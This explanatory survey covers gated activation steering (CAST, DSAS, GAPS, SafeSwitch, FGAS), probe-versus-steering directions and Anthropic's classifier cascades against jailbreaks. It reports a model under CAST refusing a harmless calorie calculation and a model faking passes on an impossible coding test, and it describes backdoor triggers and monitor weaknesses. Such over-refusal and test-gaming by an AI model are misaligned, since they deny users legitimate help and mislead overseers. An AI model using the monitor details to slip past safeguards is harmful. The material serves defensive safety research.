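Here T(h) is the output of the chosen steering method. If the method adds a vector, so that T(h) = h + αv, the blend simplifies to the general formula at the start of this section. But T can take other forms, as in LinEAS, one of the three methods the team tried, which multiplies each number in the activations by a separate factor and then adds a separate constant to each.

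In the three-dimensional example, suppose the gate gives the weapon request 0.9 and the vaccine question 0.1. The weapon request's activations become (3.8, 2, −0.8), a little short of full steering. The vaccine question's activations become (2.2, −1, 1.8), whereas CAST would have left them unchanged. A partial gate makes fewer all-or-nothing mistakes, but it applies a little steering to almost every request.

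A useless probe leaves the steering always on at about half strength, because its scores stay around 0.5. For the banana experiment, the team steered only layers where the probe was more than 75% accurate.

For each method, the team chose the setting that gave the least toxic text without much harm to the model's general abilities. Gemma 2 had a toxicity score of 18.5% without steering and 14.1% with CAST. Adding a vector all the time lowered the score to 4.5%, and adding the same vector through DSAS gates lowered it to 3.5%. CAST did much better on the larger of two Qwen models. Its score there was 11.1%, which was lower than DSAS achieved with two of the three steering methods, though DSAS with the third scored 9.8%. DSAS, the finer gate, usually does better in these tests, but not on every model.

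The same gates work in an image generator. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used them to blur pictures when the prompt mentioned a banana, a castle or one of four other things. Steering without gates blurred every picture equally. The gates mostly limited the blur to the intended pictures, but it typically covered large parts of the picture instead of just the object mentioned.

### Training the gate and the steering together

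The version of DSAS described so far trains the gates and the steering separately. Another version trains them together, using LinEAS as the steering method. The training procedure runs source sentences through the steered model and measures how far the resulting activations are, as a group, from those of the target sentences. It then adjusts the gates and the steering to reduce this distance.

This alone does not produce a gate. The measurement uses only sentences that need steering, so opening the gate helps and nothing rewards closing it. The gate values therefore drift close to 1 for all inputs, and the system reverts to always-on LinEAS.

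The remedy is a penalty on changes to the control sentences. For each one, the procedure compares the activations with and without steering, squares the difference, and averages over the set. The quantity to minimise becomes

total loss = distance from source to target + γ · average squared change to controls

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. The team used γ = 1. The gates now have to close for control sentences and open for source sentences, and they learn this without any labels saying which is which at the gate itself.

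With joint training, the gate no longer has to be a probability, so the designer can also use functions other than the logistic formula. The team tried ReLU, which outputs exactly 0 for negative scores and has no upper limit, so the gate can shut completely or steer at more than full strength.

Joint training did better than separate training on Gemma 2 and worse on the smaller Qwen model. On the larger Qwen, separate training and joint training with ReLU were nearly tied, with toxicity of 12.8% and 12.9%, while joint training with the logistic gate reached 14.8%. On Gemma 2, the logistic gate did better than ReLU.

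### Choosing which dimensions to steer

When a CAST or DSAS gate opens, every number in the activations moves along the steering vector. *GAPS*, from September 2026, argues that this is more than the task requires. Some of the numbers carry no information about toxicity, and others may already have the value that they would have in harmless text. Moving either kind disturbs the model for nothing. The method therefore adds a mask m, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each dimension:

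h′ = h + α · g(h) · m(h) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If the mask in the three-dimensional example were (0, 1, 1), a gate value of 0.9 would turn (2, 2, 1) into (2, 2, −0.8), leaving the first number unchanged.

Each entry of the mask is the product of two tests. The developer runs the first test once, in advance, to check whether a dimension distinguishes toxic text from clean text at all. The test estimates the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value in that dimension than a random clean one. A probability of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information. A dimension passes if its estimate differs from 0.5 by at least seven times the standard deviation expected from chance alone.

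This test requires strong evidence that a difference exists, but the difference can be small. The toxicity experiment used 5,000 examples of each kind, so seven standard deviations come to only about 0.04, and a dimension with a probability of 0.55 would pass.

The second test runs at every token. The developer fits one bell curve to each dimension's values in toxic text and another to its values in clean text. The mask allows steering a dimension only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If the third number averaged 1 in toxic text and −1 in clean text, with equal spread, the method would steer it whenever it was above 0. The weapon request's third number is 1, so it would pass this test.

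The experiments covered a range of steering strengths for each method, and the reported result is the lowest toxicity reached within two limits on capability loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%. The average probability the model gave to the correct answers on MMLU could fall by at most 3%.

Within this budget, Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 wrote toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS plus GAPS. These rates equal 326, 176 and 24 toxic continuations in a test of 5,000. The test at every token accounts for most of the reduction, since it alone lowered the rate to 1.26%.

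The developers chose the cut-off of seven standard deviations on this same setting, which could make the main result look better than it should. The effect is probably small, because the other cut-offs they tried, from five to nine, all gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, which is a better reason for caution. With Qwen-3, a smaller model, toxicity fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS and to 2.32% with both methods. Leaving out the test done in advance lowered it further, to 1.86%. When the task was to stop Gemma-3 from mentioning a concept such as babies or churches, DSAS cut mentions to 68% of their usual frequency and the combination cut them to 53%.

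The gain probably arises because steering fewer dimensions does less damage at a given strength, so the developer can steer more strongly before exhausting the budget.

### What SafeSwitch and FGAS read and do

Two other designs change the monitored signal or the actuator instead of making the gate finer. Han, Qian and colleagues described one in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025) and later published it as *SafeSwitch* (2025). Luo, Wei and Zhao described the other, FGAS, in *Detecting What Queries Seek* (2026).

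| | SafeSwitch | FGAS |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored signal | Activations at the end of the prompt and after three tokens of the answer | The output of one layer's feed-forward network, averaged over the prompt |
| Monitor | Two small neural networks, with their scores multiplied | Similarity to the average harmful prompt minus similarity to the average harmless one |
| Threshold | 0.5 | Set for each model, from −0.04 to 0.03 |
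| Actuator | A trained addition to the output layer | A refusal vector added at one or more later layers |

SafeSwitch is based on the observation that a dangerous answer requires both a harmful request and a model that is about to comply with it. One probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful, another estimates the probability that the model will comply, and the system multiplies the two. The product acts as a soft "and". A harmful request that the model is already going to refuse might score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the gate stays shut because no intervention is needed. The drawback is that the gate may also stay shut when both estimates are fairly high, since 0.7 × 0.7 is only 0.49.

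Han and colleagues found that the compliance probe improved once the model had begun its answer, while the probe for harmful requests got worse because the answer's words added only noise. They therefore applied the harmful-request probe at the end of the prompt and the compliance probe three tokens later. This predicted unsafe answers with an F1 score above 90% on Llama 3.1. When both designs read the prompt alone, the two-part design scored at least four points higher than a single probe. The probes still missed harmful requests on topics such as promoting a religion, and harmful requests mixed with harmless ones.

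The actuator is a second set of weights for the output layer, the part that turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token. The team trained it on refusals with explanations, written by GPT-4. If T is the ordinary weights, T_R the added weights and h the final activations, the model's next-token scores are Th when the gate is shut and (T + T_R)h when it is open. No later layer can counteract this change, whereas later layers could counteract a steering vector. The refusals also became more useful. In Llama 3.1, the share that gave reasons or suggestions rose from 33% to 70%.

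Unmodified Llama 3.1 complied with 58.1% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 2.3% with the new weights always on and 6.6% with the gate. Part of this reduction comes from training the weights on requests from the same benchmark. When the team trained them only on requests from a different benchmark, the gated model complied with 29.6%.

On safe prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones, Llama's score fell from 73.5% to 36.5% with the weights always on and to 62.5% with the gate. The estimation method used above for Hermes 2 Pro suggests that the gate opened for about 30% of these prompts in Llama and in two of the other three models, and for 45% in the last. Those rates are close to the 29% to 42% false alarm rates that other researchers found with simple probes on harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the second probe does not seem to solve this problem.

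FGAS addresses the same problem by reading a different signal. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which adds knowledge stored in the model's weights. Both add their output to a running total, which CAST reads. Luo and colleagues argue that this total mixes too many things and that the feed-forward output alone reflects the intent of a request more clearly, even when the wording disguises it.

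They reduced this output to 96 dimensions, then averaged it over 505 harmful and 505 harmless prompts to get one central point for each group. The gate opens if a new prompt is closer in direction to the harmful point than to the harmless one by at least the threshold. For one model, Phi-4-mini, the threshold is slightly negative, so the gate also opens for some prompts slightly closer to the harmless point. The actuator is the usual refusal vector, which acts on the running total a few layers later.

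FGAS and CAST handled disguised harmful requests about equally well on two of three models. With Phi-4-mini, an average of 97.8% of these requests ended in a refusal or a safe answer under FGAS, and 97.6% under CAST. With Gemma-3, the averages were 97.4% for FGAS and 98.6% for CAST. FGAS did better on Qwen-3, averaging 98.0% to CAST's 92.2%.

The difference was bigger on harmless tasks. Gemma-3 solved 84.7% of school mathematics problems without steering and 84.3% with FGAS, but only 24.7% with CAST. In one example, the model under CAST refused to calculate how many grams of chips fit into a daily calorie limit, on the grounds that the question asked about food that could cause harm.

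Sheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse with CAST when they tested AlphaSteer. But in Luo and colleagues' tests, CAST lowered Phi-4-mini's score on the same problems by only 0.3 points and Qwen-3's by about four, which again suggests a poor fit between the condition and a particular model. Luo and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward output with the running total inside their own system and got worse results. This is better evidence for their choice of signal than the comparison with CAST, which differs from their system in several ways.

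A gate that rarely opens on harmless prompts also lets the designer steer more strongly. When Luo and colleagues raised the steering strength on Qwen-3 from 0 to 3, its scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, because the gate stayed shut for nearly all of them. The model needed a strength of at least 1 to reliably refuse some disguised requests. The team could set the strength at 2 to leave a margin for requests that are harder to stop.

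## Whether a signal that detects well also steers well

CAST uses one vector to decide when to steer and another to do the steering. Using a single vector for both would be simpler, and developers do sometimes steer with a direction they first found as a probe. For this to work, the direction needs two different properties. It must *detect* the behaviour, meaning that its value predicts the behaviour, and *control* it, meaning that changing its value changes the behaviour.

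A thermometer measures a room's temperature but doesn't control it. Warming the bulb with a finger raises the reading without warming the room. A heater does control the temperature, but its output can be almost useless for estimating how warm the room is, because a good thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees by running the heater harder on colder days.

Researchers can test whether a direction controls a behaviour by adding it to the activations to see whether the behaviour appears, or by removing the part of the activations that lies along it to see whether the behaviour stops. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Adding enough of it may produce the behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for it, and removing it may have no effect if the model carries the same information elsewhere.

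### Why the best directions can differ

Suppose a model computes two numbers for every statement it reads. The first is the statement's truth (1 if true, −1 if false) plus its formality, and the second is its formality. A true statement with formality −2 has the activations (−1, −2), and a false one with formality 2 has (1, 2). If true and false statements are equally formal on average, their mean activations differ by (2, 0).

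This mean difference is a poor detector here because it uses only the first number, which is higher for the false statement than for the true one. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, so formality cancels out and the scores are 1 for the true statement and −1 for the false one.

The mean difference is better for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement gives (3, 2), the activations of a true statement with the same formality. Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), so the model treats the statement as true but also as less formal.

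Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this difference in real models. They calculated a series of directions from one formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary among examples of the same kind, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. A small λ corrects for that variation, as (1, −1) does in the example, while a very large λ gives the mean difference.

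The team tested these directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Strong steering changes more than the target, so they compared the directions at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction differed from the best detector and lay closer to the mean difference. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations when they also varied the layer. The directions came from a formula, so the result may not carry over exactly to trained probes.

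### Detection and steering scores in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored many methods separately on detection and steering. It tested them on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers in each, with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, per layer.

The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that a random text containing the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model rated whether the concept appeared in the answer, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

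| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The first three methods detect about equally well, but the best of them steers more than five times as well as the worst. The detection column alone is therefore not enough to choose between them.

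The last two rows use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable thing. The autoencoder uses two vectors per feature, one to measure how active it is and one to add it back into the activations. Wu and colleagues first chose features whose existing labels matched the concepts, then chose the feature that best detected each concept in their training examples. The second rule improved detection a great deal but made steering slightly worse. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison between methods because only the selection rule changed.

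ReFT-r1 shows that one vector can both detect and steer reasonably well if it is trained for both. But a prompt written to make the model include the concept scored 0.894, well above every steering method in the table.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench partly because of how people choose features. They gave each feature two scores, both of which start from the 20 words or word pieces that the feature's vector most promotes in the model's output.

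The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature, and measure how much more likely the listed tokens become. This requires one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

One feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did little, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and when it was amplified, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the model's layers and high output scores in the last third. A few features scored high on both, but they tended to produce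 associated words, such as "lenses" from a feature for "contact".

The team then filtered the AxBench features for the larger Gemma model, discarding those with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' scores, but their own rerun without the filter already scored higher than the original. Compared with that rerun, the filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The filtered averages also appear to leave out every concept whose feature the filter removed, so they overstate the score that a developer who needs one particular concept should expect.

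The output score still seems to measure something that detection misses. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that, within a single truth probe, the features closest in direction to the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as features chosen using information about how active they were.

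### Detectors and causal handles in a backdoored model

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a model behave differently when a secret phrase appears. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless backdoors in the Gaperon models, whose developers trained them to continue English text in French or German after certain phrases. These backdoors make a convenient test because the researchers know when the phrase is present and a program can recognise the output language.

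They call a feature a *detector* if it reliably distinguishes prompts containing the phrase from ordinary text and from plain requests for a translation. They call it a *causal handle* only if removing it stops the language switch, or if adding it causes the switch without the phrase.

The team trained sparse autoencoders on three components of the model: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running total, also known as the residual stream. In the middle of the eight-billion-parameter model, all three components contained perfect or nearly perfect detectors for both languages. Only the running total contained useful handles:

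| Component | Detects the phrase? | Controls French? | Controls German? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Yes | No | No |
| Feed-forward output | Yes | No | No |
| Running total | Yes | Yes: can start and stop it | Partly: can stop it |

In one of the best runs, adding a feature from the running total made the model continue in French 89% of the time when the phrase was absent. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of French after the phrase from 82% to 3%. Adding a perfect detector from the attention output produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the attention features did not reduce the switch to French.

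For German, removing features lowered the rate from 92% to zero, but adding features did almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model saw too little German in training. That can't fully explain the result, because one feature did induce German 93% of the time. It came from an autoencoder whose training text never included the phrases, and it may have been an ordinary German-language feature instead of part of the backdoor.

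The final layer was better for detection than for steering. Its best French feature was active for nearly all the prompts with the phrase, but by that layer the model had already selected French. Adding the feature had almost no effect, and the rate of French was 71% before the team removed the selected features and 77% after.

These are the best results from many autoencoders, and the study covers one harmless behaviour in one family of models. It shows that a perfect detector can be useless for control, but not how often this happens with behaviours such as helping with a weapon.

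A smaller and much less reliable experiment points to the same conclusion. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on its last attempt at an impossible coding test, where it could cheat by faking a pass. Steering with emotion vectors changed the cheating rate from 26% to anywhere between 4% and 44%. Subtracting the direction of a probe that predicted cheating produced no consistent change. But with only 30 to 50 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed an effect of about 20 percentage points in any condition. Two AI judges also agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and related probes did little better than chance on conditions left out of their training. LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the post under its rule against writing produced with language models.

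### When one direction does both

Some directions that detect something can also control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model for data in the JSON format, which the model always wrapped in unwanted formatting marks. One direction distinguished wrapped from clean output, and adding it removed the marks every time. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports directions that encode a text's language and are enough to change the language a model writes in. Refusal seems to be another such case. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a direction that separated the two classes almost perfectly also steered refusal in a small Llama model, but five kinds of factual knowledge in a Gemma model were detectable and did not respond to steering.

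Galeone and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked about invented places. A probe perfectly distinguished questions about invented things from questions about real ones, but adding the mean difference between the two made the model refuse less and invent more. One likely reason is that the examples differed in what the user asked, while the goal was to change how the model replied. CAST avoids this problem by taking its condition vector from requests and its behaviour vector from the openings of replies.

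Galeone and colleagues warn against measuring the angle between two directions instead of running the model. Two of their directions were about 83 degrees apart, yet both detected invented things almost perfectly. The angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction also did not predict whether steering would work.

The decision to call a tool at first seems to be a strong example of a signal that both detects and steers well. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that write out their reasoning before they either answer or call an outside program. A probe read the activations just before the first word of reasoning and predicted whether the model would call a tool, with a detection score above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

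Steering at the highest strength then reversed between 11% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100.

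However, the probe and the steering vector are different directions. Both come from activations at the same point in the text, but the probe's weights are fitted by logistic regression, like those of the simple probe described earlier, while the steering vector is a mean difference. The probe also reads only that point, while the steering acts on the prompt and everything the model writes afterwards. The study therefore shows that activations that predict a decision can also supply a vector that changes it, but not that the probe's own weights would change it.

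Even here, good detection did not guarantee control. On one benchmark, the larger model's tool calls were easy to predict, but steering against them reversed only 9% to 11% of them, and tripling the steering strength made no real difference.

### Choosing the trigger and the actuator by different tests

If a developer can't assume that a signal that detects well also steers well, the trigger and the actuator need different tests. The trigger has to separate hazardous inputs from harmless ones, including those that look alarming. It doesn't have to control anything, so the attention features in the backdoored model would make good triggers for an actuator elsewhere. If the actuator is a prewritten refusal, no direction in the model needs to control the behaviour.

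The actuator has to change the behaviour in the way its job requires, with only a small side effect. A feature that can only suppress the switch is enough to stop a backdoor, but making a model refuse means starting a behaviour, so the developer has to test whether adding the vector does that. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 features that fire most selectively on the task, then discards any that barely change the output when set to a fixed strength. For a gated system, the developer could use the selectivity ranking to find a trigger and the fixed-strength test to find an actuator.

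The best layer for detection may differ from the best layer for steering, too. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in multimodal models, steering tended to work best at an earlier layer than reading did. A trigger that reads the later layer would come too late to steer the earlier one on the same token. The designer can accept a less accurate trigger at an earlier layer, or read the whole prompt first and steer only the tokens that follow.

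A gate can disappoint even when its detector and its steering method each work well separately. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards saying "I don't know" on trivia questions. Without a gate, this raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model was wrong and its answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer. They then used a probe to choose which questions to steer. To pass, the gated version had to keep at least 80% of the gain on wrong answers that varied, and cause at most half as many needless abstentions as ungated steering on questions the model had answered correctly. The gate protected correct answers, but only the Qwen model met both conditions.

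Where one direction does detect and control, the design can be very compact. If w is that direction, with length 1, the system can remove it from the activations h:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

As in AlphaSteer, the condition is inside the actuator, because the score w · h sets how much to remove.

The drawback of using w for both the trigger and the actuator is that one mistake in w disables both, a common-cause failure. This matters most when someone discovers the fault, because the operator can't work around it by leaving the actuator on for every input until a better trigger is ready. That stopgap requires a separate actuator that still works on the cases the trigger missed.

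## Classifiers, cascades and fallbacks around the model

A gate can also be outside the model and act on the conversation instead of the activations. The monitor may be another language model that reads the text, and the actuator may stop the reply, pass the request to a different model, block a tool or call in a person.

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026, is a well-documented system of this kind. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the assistant may help with. The developers use the rules to generate example conversations, then train classifiers on those conversations. In Anthropic's example, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, a class that includes nerve agents.

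### Reading both sides of the conversation

The previous generation of the system, from 2025, had two classifiers. One checked only the user's prompt, and the other checked only the model's reply. Some attacks got past both because each side of the conversation looked harmless on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the growing reply in batches of tokens, together with the prompt. The team needed no new training method. They took the existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the reply as well as the prompt.

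To compare the designs, the team paid outside testers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the earlier design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

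That is about half the earlier design's rate, but the numbers are small. At the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The time needed to find an attack is more encouraging. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

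The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair because a Haiku-sized model, instead of a smaller one, now read the replies.

### Why escalation allows a low threshold

To reduce compute, the team turned the system into a cascade by adding a classifier that uses less compute than the original and runs before it. This first classifier reads every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the original classifier reads the exchange too and makes the decision.

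The team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data. At that setting, it flagged about 10% of traffic. Refusing that many exchanges would be unworkable for any company, but sending them to a second, more compute-intensive classifier is practical. A false flag uses some extra compute, but the user still gets an answer if the second classifier finds nothing wrong. The second classifier can't correct a missed attack because it never sees the exchange, so the first stage should flag too much rather than too little.

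Take an invented example with 10,000 harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones. A cheap classifier working alone, with a high threshold, refuses 50 of the harmless exchanges and 80 of the harmful ones. With a low threshold, it flags 1,000 harmless and 98 harmful exchanges and passes them on. If the expensive classifier clears 99.5% of the harmless ones and catches 95% of the harmful ones, the cascade refuses 5 harmless exchanges and 93 harmful ones. It does better on both counts. (A real second stage would probably do worse on escalated exchanges than on ordinary traffic, since these are the confusing ones.)

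The cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers and e is the share of traffic that the system escalates. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one, so with e = 0.1 the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive classifier on everything. Compared with the original exchange classifier, the total saving was a factor of 5.4, but the cascade does not deserve all the credit. A newer and more efficient version of the expensive classifier gave a factor of 3 by itself.

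Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found attacks that did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The first stage can screen for a topic instead of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier that detects only whether a conversation is about biology, so a student's biology homework question would also go to the second stage.

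Cascades are also useful for searching old records, where speed matters less. When Anthropic looked for test runs in which its models had reached the internet, a simple scan covered about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them, or 2%, to Claude for review.

### A linear probe as the first stage

The first-stage classifier still accounted for 77% of the cascade's computation because it read everything, so the team replaced it with a linear probe on the activations of the model writing the reply. The team estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

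A long reply gives the probe thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. To guard against this, training averages the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens before applying the squeezing function. If one harmless word gets a raw score of 6 and the 15 tokens before it get −3 each, the probability of harm at that word would be 99.8% without smoothing. With smoothing, the average score is (6 − 45)/16 ≈ −2.4, which corresponds to about 8%. A harmful passage can still trigger the probe without any extreme score, because 16 tokens in a row with a score of 2 would average 2, or 88%.

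In use, the system replaces the window with a running average:

new average = β · latest score + (1 − β) · old average

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average responds. This version stores only one number between tokens. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in tests. Much longer windows did worse, probably because they dilute a short harmful passage.

The training labels were another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may open with a harmless paragraph. If the same paragraph also opens harmless exchanges, ordinary training pushes its score towards the middle. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token position t its own weight in the training loss:

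weight at t = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the smoothed score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. A position that scores 2 gets about 150 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even in an exchange labelled harmful, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange dominates the loss.

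The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. With activations from all layers, it missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, which was better than the low-compute classifier and nearly as good as the high-compute one. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which would be a serious fault in a classifier that refuses requests but is acceptable in a first stage.

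### Combining the probe with the classifier

When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system keeps the probe's score and combines it with the expensive classifier's:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Suppose the system stops replies with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −1.25, so the reply continues. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, so the system stops a reply that the classifier alone would have let through.

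Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Monitoring a different signal can therefore reduce shared errors without separate training data.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Live traffic flagged or refused |
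|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing cost is the strongest result. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the cost formula gives about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the cascade of two text classifiers, which accounts for the eightfold saving between the last two rows. The final system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4.

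The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. But their later version of that design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had refusal rates below the final system's flag rate. The share of flags that were correct depends on how rare dangerous exchanges are.

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is also too little evidence to show that the final system is more robust than the two before it. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the earlier design. This is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps, although the questions, rewards and underlying models changed between tests.

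### Choosing what the gate does

Cunningham and colleagues' system stops the reply, but the same trigger could start other actions. The best choice depends on how fast the action works, how much harm a false alarm does, and whether the action can be undone.

| Action | Speed | Cost of a spurious trip | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the reply | Immediate | The user gets no answer | The user can try again, but can't unread what has appeared |
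| Hand over to a fallback model | About as long as a new reply takes | The user gets a weaker answer | The user can often switch back |
| Withhold a tool | Immediate, before the tool runs | The task stalls or continues without the tool | Yes, by allowing the call later |
| Ask a human | Minutes to days | A delay and the reviewer's time | Yes, as long as the action waits for approval |

Stopping the reply is the simplest action and depends on the fewest other parts. Switching to a fallback model makes false alarms less disruptive, which justifies a lower threshold, just as escalation does within a cascade. A fallback model is suitable only when the danger comes from an ability it lacks. Passing a request for insults to a weaker model would achieve little, because weaker models can write insults too.

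Switching models in the middle of a reply does not remove what the user has already read. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how Anthropic's developer interface keeps the partial reply, marks the point of the switch, and has the fallback model continue from there. If the fallback model is overloaded, the request ends in a refusal.

Withholding a tool matters most for agents, which are models that run programs, edit files or use websites. A deleted file may be impossible to recover, so the check has to come before the action. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare every proposed tool call with the approved scope of the work. It says they should deny unauthorised calls and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval. When review is unavailable, they should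 "fail closed", meaning that the call doesn't run, which is the opposite of the default in the chat example.

A human in a gated system can be the last monitor in a cascade, approving or rejecting a waiting tool call, or part of the actuator, suspending a user's account. OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that sends too much suspicious security traffic through its API. If the organisation gives each user an identifier, OpenAI may instead cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. Suspension is slow and also blocks harmless requests, but it can stop someone who keeps trying new wordings.

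Human review is practical only near the end of a cascade. If a service had a million exchanges a day and the escalation and flag rates of Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe would escalate 55,000 exchanges and the combined score would flag 500. At three minutes per case, reviewing the escalated exchanges would take 2,750 hours a day, or about 340 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the flagged ones would take 25 hours, or about three people.

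The human who approves an action can also be the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training its models to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. Asking for confirmation protects users from the model's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the harmful result. It also has no separate trigger, because the model itself has to identify risky actions.

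### How deployed products route flagged requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both began to use fallback models in 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the fallback works for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. When classifiers detect signs of suspicious cyber activity, the system sends high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. The checks applied to whole accounts at first, but OpenAI planned to check single requests instead in most cases. Users who lose access can regain it by verifying their identity.

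At first, not all users could see the switch. According to a post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company still planned to add notices to its Codex products.

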